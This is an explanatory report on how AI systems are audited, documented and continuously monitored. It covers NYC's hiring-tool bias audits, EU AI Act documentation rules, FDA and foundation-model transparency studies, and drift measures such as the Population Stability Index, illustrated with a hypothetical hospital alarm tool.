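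Even a formula this simple does not guarantee comparable results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In 54%, at least one was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but the team published its data and code.

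Most of these impossible ratios arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white applicants, 24% of Black applicants and 40% of a group that makes up 1% of the total. The law allows the auditor to leave out ratios for groups below 2%. An auditor who still uses the small group's rate for comparison will report an impact ratio of 24/40 = 0.60 for Black applicants, while one who ignores the small group will report 24/30 = 0.80. Only the second result meets the four-fifths rule, although both come from the same tool and data.

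Auditors also used very different data. About 75% of the audit reports relied on records from actual hiring, 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source in the remaining 9%. In one audit that used test data, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. In another, the selection rates were identical for every group. Neither result gives job applicants much information about how the tools treat real people.

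Even when an audit uses real records, they may come from other employers, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports published by different companies, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and two others had used the same analyses of tools from the supplier HireVue. This may be legal, but employers set their own cut-off scores. A tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median while giving men most of the top scores. An employer that interviewed only the highest-scoring 5% would select far more men, and the required audit would not show this difference.

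Missing information causes further uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.80, but another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or about 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 women instead, their rate would be 60%, higher than the men's 50%.

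Gerchick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it assumes everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure dropped to 28%.

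Readers of the reports would not always have noticed these problems. One auditing firm said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

### How well the city enforces the law

Many employers published nothing. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study from the law's early period, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because they have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An outsider can't tell whether such an employer has no relevant tool, has decided that its tool does not count, or is ignoring the law.

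The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to the business article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

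The department had received only two complaints, which was weak evidence that employers were complying. Job applicants often don't know that AI tools are screening them, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. People who wanted to complain might not have reached the right office, since city staff correctly directed only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls. The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits, so stricter enforcement could bring it more work.

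### What auditors have to work with

Part of the inconsistency comes from the tools available to auditors. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for auditing AI, including checklists and guidebooks as well as software, and reports on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from companies, public agencies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups. Almost half of the tools help auditors find or manage standards, and about three in ten measure a system's performance. Only about a dozen give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, and just two help them communicate their results.

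Although there were many standards tools, auditors did not always know which standard to apply. Many of the tools are statements of principle, and only 8% included any code or data. Practitioners complained that the guidance was too vague, or that it concentrated on fairness and neglected subjects such as privacy and explainability. Even when a law specified what to look for, they were often unsure which metric would measure it. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, in which 62% used existing software tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

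The interviewees wanted standards that were both more uniform and better suited to particular uses, which is possible only if each kind of system has its own standard.

Access to data was one of the most common difficulties. One auditor from a campaign group said that companies usually give access only to people willing to praise their technology. Outsiders can collect evidence themselves, for example by creating fictional user accounts, but the software they need often breaks when a website changes. Two auditors may therefore examine different evidence about the same system, depending on whether the company cooperates with them. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it largely through their own contacts in North America and Europe, so the interviews are better evidence of which problems auditors meet than of how common those problems are.

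### Would two teams reach the same verdict?

No published study appears to have compared the verdicts of several independent teams assessing the same AI system with the same method. Nobody therefore knows how often two teams would agree if both used the Fraunhofer catalogue, Z-Inspection or the maturity matrix. The available evidence gives little reason to expect close agreement.

The Comptroller's review in New York comes nearest to such a test, because two public bodies checked the same 32 companies under the same law. The department found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, even though compliance with the law should be much easier to judge than whether a system is trustworthy. Some of the difference may be due to effort, since the Comptroller's staff were looking for things the department had missed.

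Verdicts from different assessments are not comparable when the assessors made different choices. A buyer who learned that two emotion recognition systems had both "met the Fraunhofer criteria" would not know whether one had needed 60% accuracy and the other 90%. The written reasons that the catalogue requires would help, because they would show the buyer both targets. The buyer could then disregard the verdicts and compare the measurements, but only if both teams had used the same or similar test images.

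A proper study would have to include bad systems as well as good ones, because teams that pass most systems will often agree by chance. If two teams each independently passed 90% of systems at random, they would both pass a system 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they would agree in 82% of cases. If two real teams with the same pass rates agreed in 85% of cases, their score after correcting for chance would be only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17, well below the 0.52 that Bean and colleagues' experts reached.

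The amount of work required is probably one reason nobody has done this. If five teams each assessed 20 systems, that would be 100 assessments, and with Z-Inspection each would need at least ten experts. Researchers could avoid most of that work by giving every team the same file of test results, documents and interview transcripts. This would show whether assessors judge the same evidence in the same way, but not whether they would have gathered the same evidence themselves.

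## What should development documentation record, and how good is it in practice?

Giving five teams the same file would be a fair test only if the file contained what they needed to reach a verdict, and many developers could not supply such a file. With good documentation, an assessor can trace a claim about a system to the test behind it, and the test to the data it used. After an accident, an investigator can also trace the failure to a decision made during development. Suppose the hospital alarm tool misses a patient whose only warning sign was high blood lactate. The design notes might show that the developers left lactate out because many hospitals rarely measure it. The investigator would then know that the tool could miss similar patients wherever it is used, whereas without the notes the miss could look like a chance error.

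NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, quotes the accounting firm PwC's list of the records it would need to audit an AI system. The list includes the company's governance structure, the training data and how developers processed them, the results of tests throughout development, and the design and results of any recalibration. Most of these records describe how the developers built the system, which an auditor cannot work out by testing the final version.

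### The main forms of documentation

Researchers and companies have designed separate documents for data, models and whole systems. The AI Act requires one file that covers all three, plus an automatic record of what the system does in use.

| Form | What it describes | Typical contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Purpose, origin, make-up, cleaning, labelling, known gaps | Developers who reuse the data |
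| Model card | A trained model | Intended and unsuitable uses, test results, limitations | People choosing a model |
| System card | A model and the software around it | How the parts work together and affect users | Users and the public |
| Technical file (Article 11 and Annex IV) | A high-risk system | Design choices, data, tests, risks, oversight, changes | Notified bodies and authorities |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | A high-risk system in operation | Events with their times | Providers, deployers and investigators |

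Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled datasheets for datasets on the datasheets that come with electronic components. The creators of a dataset answer a set of questions about it, including who might be missing from the data. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, in which developers would report results separately for groups such as women and older people, because a good average can hide a poor result for one group.

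Meta developed system cards to explain, for example, how Facebook and Instagram choose the content they show. *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process* (Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Mozilla Foundation criticised these cards for lacking substance. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also call their long reports on safety tests "system cards".

Article 11 of the AI Act's 2024 text requires the provider of a high-risk system to write the technical file before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the provider must explain its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, describe where the data came from and how people labelled them, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also state how accurate the system is for the specific groups on whom it is meant to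 be used, and explain why its performance measures are suitable. Small companies may use a simplified form. Makers of medical devices write a single file that satisfies both the AI Act and device law.

Annex IV specifies the topics that documentation must cover but not the level of detail, so a provider could describe its labelling in one sentence or in twenty pages. The annex also does not list the groups for which accuracy must be reported separately, so the maker of the hospital tool might compare accuracy for men and women without checking whether it varies by age.

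Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people recognise dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked it. For a hospital tool, the provider largely decides what to log. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The provider must keep the technical file for ten years. A family that complained after a year might therefore find a full description of the tool but no record of what it did in their case.

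ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (TR 104 119, 2025) tries to bring these forms together. ETSI is one of three recognised European standards organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Its approach is to work out what needs documenting, who will read the document, when to write or revise it, and which format suits it. An auditor may need machine-readable data, while a patient needs a plain explanation of how the hospital uses her records. ETSI treats documentation as a continuing process that starts again whenever developers retrain or otherwise modify the system.

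ETSI also compared existing documentation forms with what the AI Act requires. The forms covered data fairly well, but only five adequately covered how developers had validated their data and assessed the impact on people. Most included little about the system as a whole, and even less about human oversight and monitoring. A company that carefully filled in a datasheet and a model card would therefore still have to write much of the documentation the Act requires.

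TR 104 119 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but no presumption of conformity. It is also unfinished. In *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Jankovic (2026) writes that the ETSI committee she chairs planned to try the approach on real cases in 2026, refine its measures of documentation quality in 2027 and define formats for people and machines in 2028. For now, a provider can learn which headings to use but has little help judging whether the text under them is good enough.

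Even the headings vary widely. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 model cards, with information about usage under 97 different labels. They propose 20 to 30 core fields in a format that software can read. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) describes software that would regularly compare a reference template with good model cards, so that the template could keep up with practice.

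### Checking one claim

If the maker of the hospital tool states that it "works equally well for patients over 75", an assessor would need records from several stages of development to check this.

| Record | What it should show | What the assessor cannot rule out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or instructions for use | What "equally well" means, in detection rates and false alarms | The maker compared only one of the two |
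| Test report | Number of older patients, results, tool version and alarm level | The older group was too small to support the claim |
| Datasheet for the test data | Hospitals, exclusions and the definition of deterioration | The test left out the frailest patients |
| Datasheet for the training data | Which patients the model learned from | The same patients appeared in the test |
| Design notes | Which comparisons the developers ran | They tried several age limits and reported the most flattering |
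| Change log | What has changed since the test | The result belongs to an older version |

The test report matters because results from a small group can make a weak claim look strong. Suppose the test includes 140 patients who deteriorated, 60 of them over 75 and 80 younger. The tool detects 48 of the older patients (80%) and 66 of the younger ones (82.5%). The gap is only 2.5 percentage points, but with so few patients its margin of error is about 13 points, so the tool's true detection rate for older patients could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points lower than for younger ones to 11 points higher. A model card that gave only the two percentages would not show this uncertainty.

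The datasheet for the test data could reveal a larger problem. It might show that the developers counted a patient as deteriorating only if doctors moved the patient to intensive care, which doctors often decide against for very frail people. If 100 older patients had deteriorated and doctors had moved only 60 of them, the test's detection rate would leave out the other 40. The tool might have caught 48 of the 60 (80%) but only 16 of the 40, which would give a true detection rate of 64%. An assessor who repeated the calculation in the test report would still get 80%, because the error is in the definition of deterioration.

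If the tool later misses an 82-year-old patient, the logs might show that the blood pressure readings never arrived, that the score stayed just below the alarm level, or that the alarm sounded and nobody came. These explanations point to decisions by the hospital's technicians, the developers and the ward's managers, respectively. Without logs, these people could all blame one another, and documentation from the design stage would not settle the dispute.

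### What medical device makers publish

Hospitals that want to check such a claim usually have to start with public documents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, publishes a summary of the evidence for many of them. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 of these summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025. They searched the text for words such as "fairness" and "traceability", and seven researchers then judged whether each mention was real evidence. They also checked summaries where the search found nothing, in case the makers had used other words.

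The team looked for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in health care. It removed 586 summaries because they had no relevant evidence and calculated its percentages from the remaining 519. The results look considerably worse when calculated from all 1,105 summaries.

| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
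|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, estimates of uncertainty | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians, fit with their work | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for separate groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origin of data and model, logging | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted regions that influenced the result | 3.5% | 1.6% |

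Salih and colleagues report that 24.7% of summaries had no evidence for any principle. Including the removed summaries raises the figure to about 65%. No summary had evidence for all six principles.

By this count, only about one summary in eight would give a hospital a comparison between groups of patients, and that comparison might not concern age. Salih and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 692 FDA-approved devices, in which 81.6% of the reports gave no information on patients' ages. A hospital could not use such a report to check the claim about patients over 75.

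Within the smaller group of 519, the share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Newer summaries were no more likely than older ones to cover at least three principles.

These figures cover only what the public can read. The FDA also receives confidential submissions, which may contain the missing results, so a poor summary does not show that a device is poor or that its maker failed to test it. The researchers scored each principle only as yes or no, so a careful study of ten age groups and a brief comparison of two would have counted equally.

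### What the largest AI developers publish

Outsiders have also measured the openness of companies that build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 such companies on 100 indicators. The indicators include whether a company discloses the size of its training data and publishes a log of changes to the model.

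In the 2025 edition of the index, which appears to be the latest, the average score was 41 out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023, when the index began, and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The 17-point drop does not mean that companies became less open by that amount, because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same as in 2024, 55 were new, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to state which abilities it had specifically trained the model for. Four companies were new to the index and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

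Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the index, 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers gathered the information for six companies themselves, with help from an AI agent. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort a company puts into answering.

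Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, far more than most other companies' scores under the same new indicators, although Mistral had also stopped submitting a report.

The missing information would matter to an assessor. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for. A high score may therefore mean that the model had already seen some of the questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

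Another attempt to score documentation produced a very different result. Mamirov and colleagues used software to search the web for public documents on 50 models, then had three language models vote on whether each required item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The exercise cost less than $3 in total and gave xAI a score of about 80%.

The two scores differ partly because they give weight to different information. The *Atlas* bases 45% of its score on safety tests and critical risks, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on such subjects. The index gives about a third of its points for information on data, computing power and other resources used in development. Both scores could be accurate, but a customer who saw only one would be misled about how open xAI is. Until there is a standard for what documentation must contain, scores for documents will be as hard to compare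 as the assessments of AI systems that rely on those documents.

### What ordinary developers publish

Most AI models come from smaller developers, many of whom share them on the platform Hugging Face. The largest study of their documentation, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), describes the platform in October 2022, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It found model cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models (43%). Popular models were much more likely to have one, and models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

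Many of the cards were incomplete. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% described limitations and 47% described evaluation. Only 27% of the evaluation sections included results, which suggests roughly 4% of all cards did. The results usually covered a whole test set at once, so readers could not tell from them whether a model worked worse for older people, for example. The researchers used keywords and software to classify the text, so these percentages are approximate.

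Liang and colleagues also tested whether better documentation makes a model more popular. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (margin of error 11% to 48%), while the control group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% in the control group. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the later batch also included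 Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the control group as well.

The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that developers gain users by writing better model cards. It also could not show whether the cards helped people choose suitable models, since a card that describes a model's faults well should sometimes persuade people not to download it.

### Why companies write less than they could

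The Hugging Face employee took about 40 minutes to write each model card, so writing time cannot fully explain why popular models had none. But the employee could only describe what was already known. Finding out how a model performs for patients over 75, for example, takes much longer, and the results may be unwelcome.

The fear of rivals and lawsuits that Papakonstantinou and colleagues described may be well founded. Suppose one maker of hospital alarms tests older patients separately and publishes a detection rate of 70%, compared with 82% for younger patients. A rival never runs the test. A hospital that compares the two brochures will see a weakness only in the first product. If an 80-year-old dies after a missed alarm, the family's lawyer can show that the first company knew about the problem, while the rival can say it did not know. A court might still blame the rival for not testing,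 but the rival's managers may consider that the smaller risk. Companies are therefore discouraged from running such tests as well as from publishing the results.

The results of the transparency index fit this explanation. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and it is also the subject of expensive copyright cases, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. Companies may also withhold information about their data to keep competitors from copying their methods.

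Business customers can give companies a reason to disclose more because, unlike people using a free chatbot, they can demand documents before they sign a contract. On average, the four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine for information about the resources behind their models. Wan and colleagues also noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle, and suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

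Companies earn little trust with unchecked statements, and some documents seem to protect the author more than they inform the reader. In the 100 most popular model cards that Liang and colleagues studied, 89% of the sections on limitations included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in production. Such a warning may be sensible, but a hospital cannot learn from it which patients the model is likely to miss.

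The people in a company who know most about an AI system may have little reason to document it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reports that practitioners often think documentation counts less toward promotion than product work. Some leave questions blank instead of looking for the answers. Mamirov and colleagues add that engineers, safety teams and communications staff tend to keep separate records, so nobody has all the information.

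For small companies, cost is a more serious obstacle. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) say in *Simplifying software compliance* that few people understand both the law and the technology well enough to write the AI Act's technical file. They explored whether ChatGPT and a specialised compliance tool could help developers draft it. Such tools may well save time on the wording, but they can't supply test results that the company never obtained.

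### Do records made during development cost less?

Developers might save some effort later by documenting their work as they go. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), a case study from IBM, explains that developers usually begin with many small experiments, abandon some and return to others, and rarely record important decisions about training data. After six months, for example, a developer may remember that the team rejected one hospital's records but not why. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* warns that reconstructing this information later can be "time-consuming and error prone", a finding it takes from earlier research. Autischer and colleagues faced this problem when they had to estimate the ages of the people in their photographs.

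*Applying SHAPR in AI-Assisted Research Software Development* (2026) describes a researcher who took short notes while building a share-trading system. AI software later turned the notes into organised documents. This reportedly made documentation less work and lost less information. But it was a single project without a comparison, so the evidence can't show how much time the notes saved or whether they contained fewer errors.

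In Liang and colleagues' study, only 639 of the 32,111 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and software appears to have written 542 of those automatically when it built the model. This is indirect evidence that developers document more when their tools do it for them. It does not show that the figures were correct, and software that can record a model's settings or energy use will not capture the team's reasons for rejecting a dataset.

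The evidence is good enough to justify asking developers to write a short note when they make each decision, since these notes take little effort. It doesn't show how much time the notes save. Researchers could measure this by asking some teams to document their work as they go and others to do so at the end, then comparing the hours spent and checking both sets of documents against the original files.

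### Absent, unpublished and false records

If an assessor finds no reliable result for patients over 75, the developer may never have run the test, may have kept the result private, or may have published a result that is wrong. Salih and colleagues' figures do not separate tests that device makers skipped from tests they ran but left out of the summary.

Requiring developers to publish records does not help if the records do not exist, so the law or the customer also has to require developers to create them, as Article 11 does, preferably while the information is still available. The hospital tool's maker can run the missing comparison in an afternoon if it kept the patients' ages with the test data, but it may have to collect new data if it deleted the ages to protect privacy.

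When a record exists but is private, people assessing the system need access to it. Notified bodies and authorities can examine the AI Act's technical file, but the public cannot. A hospital receives the instructions for use, which must describe performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", but it could insist on the age results in its contract. Salih and colleagues want public summaries to have a standard section on trustworthiness, so that a missing result would at least be obvious. But publishing everything could backfire, because developers may write less candid notes if they expect competitors and lawyers to read them. Giving assessors confidential access avoids much of that problem.

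Neither remedy helps if the record is false. A longer template may make matters worse, since a completed form looks reassuring even when its contents are false. Software that scores documents for completeness, as Mamirov and colleagues' does, could give an invented test result the same mark as a real one. An independent assessor has to check at least a sample of the claims. For the hospital tool, the assessor could request the records of the 60 older patients, run the current version on them and see whether it raises 48 correct alarms. The requirement for signed and dated test reports also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Under the 2024 text of the Act, a company that gives authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

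Many false statements in documentation were true when written. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers seldom revise their documentation after major updates, so a model card may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A developer can prevent this by linking every result to a version and releasing a new version only when its tests and documents are ready. But even if the model stays the same, the claim about patients over 75 could become false if a hospital opens a ward for much frailer people. The developer would have no reason to revise the card unless someone was still measuring how well the tool worked there.

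## How does continuous monitoring work?

Continuous monitoring is meant to show when old test results no longer apply, ideally before many people are harmed. Someone repeatedly measures the system in use, compares each result with a limit, and investigates when a result crosses it. The calculations are mostly simple, but it is harder to decide what to measure before anyone knows the correct answers, and how large a change should count as a problem.

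### Why a test result expires

The most visible cause is a change in the inputs, or *data drift*. The patients on a ward may be older than before, or a flu outbreak may fill the beds with people who have a fast pulse and a high temperature. The tool may still work as well as it did for each kind of patient, but the developers tested it on a different mix.

In *concept drift*, the relation between the inputs and the correct outputs changes. Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags large foreign payments, and criminals respond by making payments of about €40 to local shops. Honest customers make thousands of such payments every day, so the overall mix of payments hardly changes. But a €40 payment to a local shop is now more likely to be fraudulent than it was when the bank tested the detector.

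A test result also becomes outdated when someone updates the model. For example, a company that builds a customer-service assistant on another firm's language model may receive a new version without asking for it, and its test report then covers a version the assistant no longer uses.

People may also start to use an unchanged system differently. Nurses who have learned to trust the alarm may make fewer rounds of their own. The tool would miss the same patients as before, but the nurses would be less likely to notice them.

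These causes require different evidence. A provider can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but can confirm concept drift only after learning some of the correct answers. A version log shows when the model changed. To find out that nurses make fewer rounds, someone has to visit the ward or ask them.

### The monitoring loop

Suppose the maker of the hospital tool has promised that the tool will catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients. To monitor whether it does, the maker first chooses a *measure*, here the detection rate, probably along with the number of false alarms per shift.

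The maker then sets a threshold and a frequency. For example, it might calculate the detection rate every three months and investigate if the rate falls below 75%. The threshold is lower than the promised 80% because some results will fall below 80% by chance, even if the tool works as well as before.

Next, the maker needs evidence from both the tool and the hospital. The tool's logs show when it raised an alarm, but only the hospital's records show which patients deteriorated, so the maker and the hospital have to agree on how to share this data. They also have to define deterioration as the original test did.

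Software can compare the result with the threshold and send an alert, but the alert is useful only if it reaches someone with the authority to act. That person has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. If the blood pressure readings have stopped arriving, a technician should repair the connection. If the patients have changed, the maker may need to retrain the model or adjust the alarm level. The hospital may have to switch the tool off on the affected ward until then.

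After any correction, the maker has to retest the system for other problems as well as the one it meant to fix. For example, a model retrained on frail patients may identify more of them but fewer of the other patients. If the new version passes, its results become the baseline for the next round of monitoring.

### Detecting change without the correct answers

When the correct answers are not yet available, a provider can at least check whether the inputs still resemble those in the training or test data. A common measure is the *Population Stability Index* (PSI), which banks have long used to check whether their borrowers still resemble the people for whom they built a credit-scoring model. The user divides the population into categories and compares each category's old share with its new one:

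PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the hospital tool's developers tested it on patients of whom 50% were under 60, 30% were 60 to 74, and 20% were 75 or over. The shares on the ward are now 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Age group | Old share | New share | New minus old | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
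| Under 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 60 to 74 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 or over | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.241** |

A category adds to the index whether its share grows or shrinks. GARP's *Probability of Default Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index*, an article from an association of risk managers, explains that when a share falls, the difference and the logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive. The index is therefore zero if no share has changed and positive otherwise.

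Conventions differ on whether 0.24 is a large value. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change, so 0.24 would be moderate. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, treats 0.2 as a severe difference. It sensibly advises users to reconsider the limits according to how well they match the model's actual performance.

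The choice of categories also affects the index. If the hospital had used only two age groups, under 75 and 75 or over, the shares would have moved from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, and the index would have been 0.196. With a limit of 0.20, the same patients on the ward would trigger an alert with three age groups but not with two.

*Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a page by the monitoring software vendor AryaXAI, points out that small categories can have a surprisingly large influence on the index. A category that grows from 1% to 5% adds 0.064 to the index, while one that grows from 50% to 54% adds only 0.003. This is useful if the small category consists of patients for whom the tool works badly, but a nuisance if the category hardly matters.

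Fixed limits also do not account for sample size. Suppose a hospital divides its patients into ten equally common categories and compares 50 new patients with a very large old sample. The index would exceed 0.20 by chance in more than a third of such comparisons, but almost never with 200 new patients. For a bank with 100,000 new applications, an index of 0.05 would be far too large to be a chance result, yet it would count as little change under the rule of thumb.

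### Why the index and accuracy can disagree

Calculating the PSI doesn't require correct answers because the formula uses only the share of patients in each category. For the same reason, the PSI cannot show whether the tool's predictions are right. In the following three cases, the same change in the ward's age groups gives an index of 0.24 but affects accuracy differently.

| Accuracy for under 60, 60 to 74, and 75 or over | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
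|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90%, 80%, 60% | 81% | 75% |
| 60%, 80%, 90% | 72% | 78% |

If the tool works equally well at every age, a shift toward older patients does no harm, and an alert would lead the maker to look for a problem that does not exist. If it works best for older patients, the shift improves overall accuracy.

The index can also stay at zero while accuracy falls. Suppose doctors start giving many patients a drug that slows the heart. A racing pulse used to be one of the tool's best warning signs, but some patients now deteriorate without one. An index based on age stays at zero because the mix of ages has not changed. An index based on pulse would probably rise, but no index of inputs would rise in the bank example, where fraudulent payments look like ordinary €40 payments.

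A provider can reduce these errors by calculating the index for several inputs and for the model's scores. But each index describes only one variable. Age and blood pressure could both keep their old distributions while high blood pressure became more common among the young and less common among the old. The index is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely. AryaXAI also suggests calculating it after performance has dropped, to check whether the population has changed.

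### Late answers and false alarms

Monitoring accuracy directly avoids this problem, but the correct answers may not be known until much later. Suppose a lender wants to know whether borrowers repay for a year. If a recession in March changes who defaults, the lender will not have complete results for that month's loans until the following March. Meanwhile it can watch for early signs, such as a missed first payment, as long as they still predict default in the new conditions. The lender can never observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

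The hospital learns within a day whether a patient has deteriorated, but it still has to wait for enough cases to estimate the tool's detection rate. Suppose 50 patients deteriorate each month, the tool's true detection rate is 80%, and the threshold is 75%. The maker could check the rate every month or every three months.

| | Monthly check (50 cases) | Quarterly check (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|
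| Chance of a false alert at each check, if the true rate is still 80% | About 19% | About 6% |
| Chance of at least one false alert in a year | About 92% | About 23% |
| Chance that a check detects a fall to 70% | About 78% | About 91% |

Monthly checks would usually reveal a sudden fall sooner, but the maker would investigate more than two false alerts a year on average. It could lower the monthly threshold to avoid some of them, but it would then miss more real problems.

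Automated checks take little effort to run, so providers may be tempted to run many of them. If a system checks 20 measures every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alert, it will produce about 73 false alerts a year. Engineers may then start to ignore alerts, as nurses do on wards where most alarms are false.

One way to reduce false alerts is to send an alert only after a measure has exceeded its limit several days in a row. If daily results were independent, a 1% chance of a false alert on one day would fall to one in a million for three consecutive days. In practice, each daily measurement often covers the previous week or month, so one unusual day affects several results and the rule prevents fewer false alerts. Waiting also delays genuine alerts, which may be harmless for a sales forecast but would be serious if the hospital tool had stopped receiving blood pressure readings.

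### ETSI's continuous audit

ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) turns this loop into a formal assessment. A provider that follows it repeatedly measures an AI system against written requirements, and the system's *conformity status* (a statement of whether it meets them) changes with the results.

The method comes largely from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) describes the same framework and extends it to providers of general-purpose models. Knoblauch and Großmann both work at the institute, and Großmann also chairs the ETSI working group on AI (ETSI, 2026). Their main argument is that a system may change several times between audits without anyone assessing it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*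 puts the usual interval between audits at six to twelve months.

Continuous monitoring begins with *scoping*, in which the provider collects the laws, standards, contracts and internal policies that apply to the system. If they conflict, legal obligations take priority, followed by harmonised standards, and then by industry practice and company policy.

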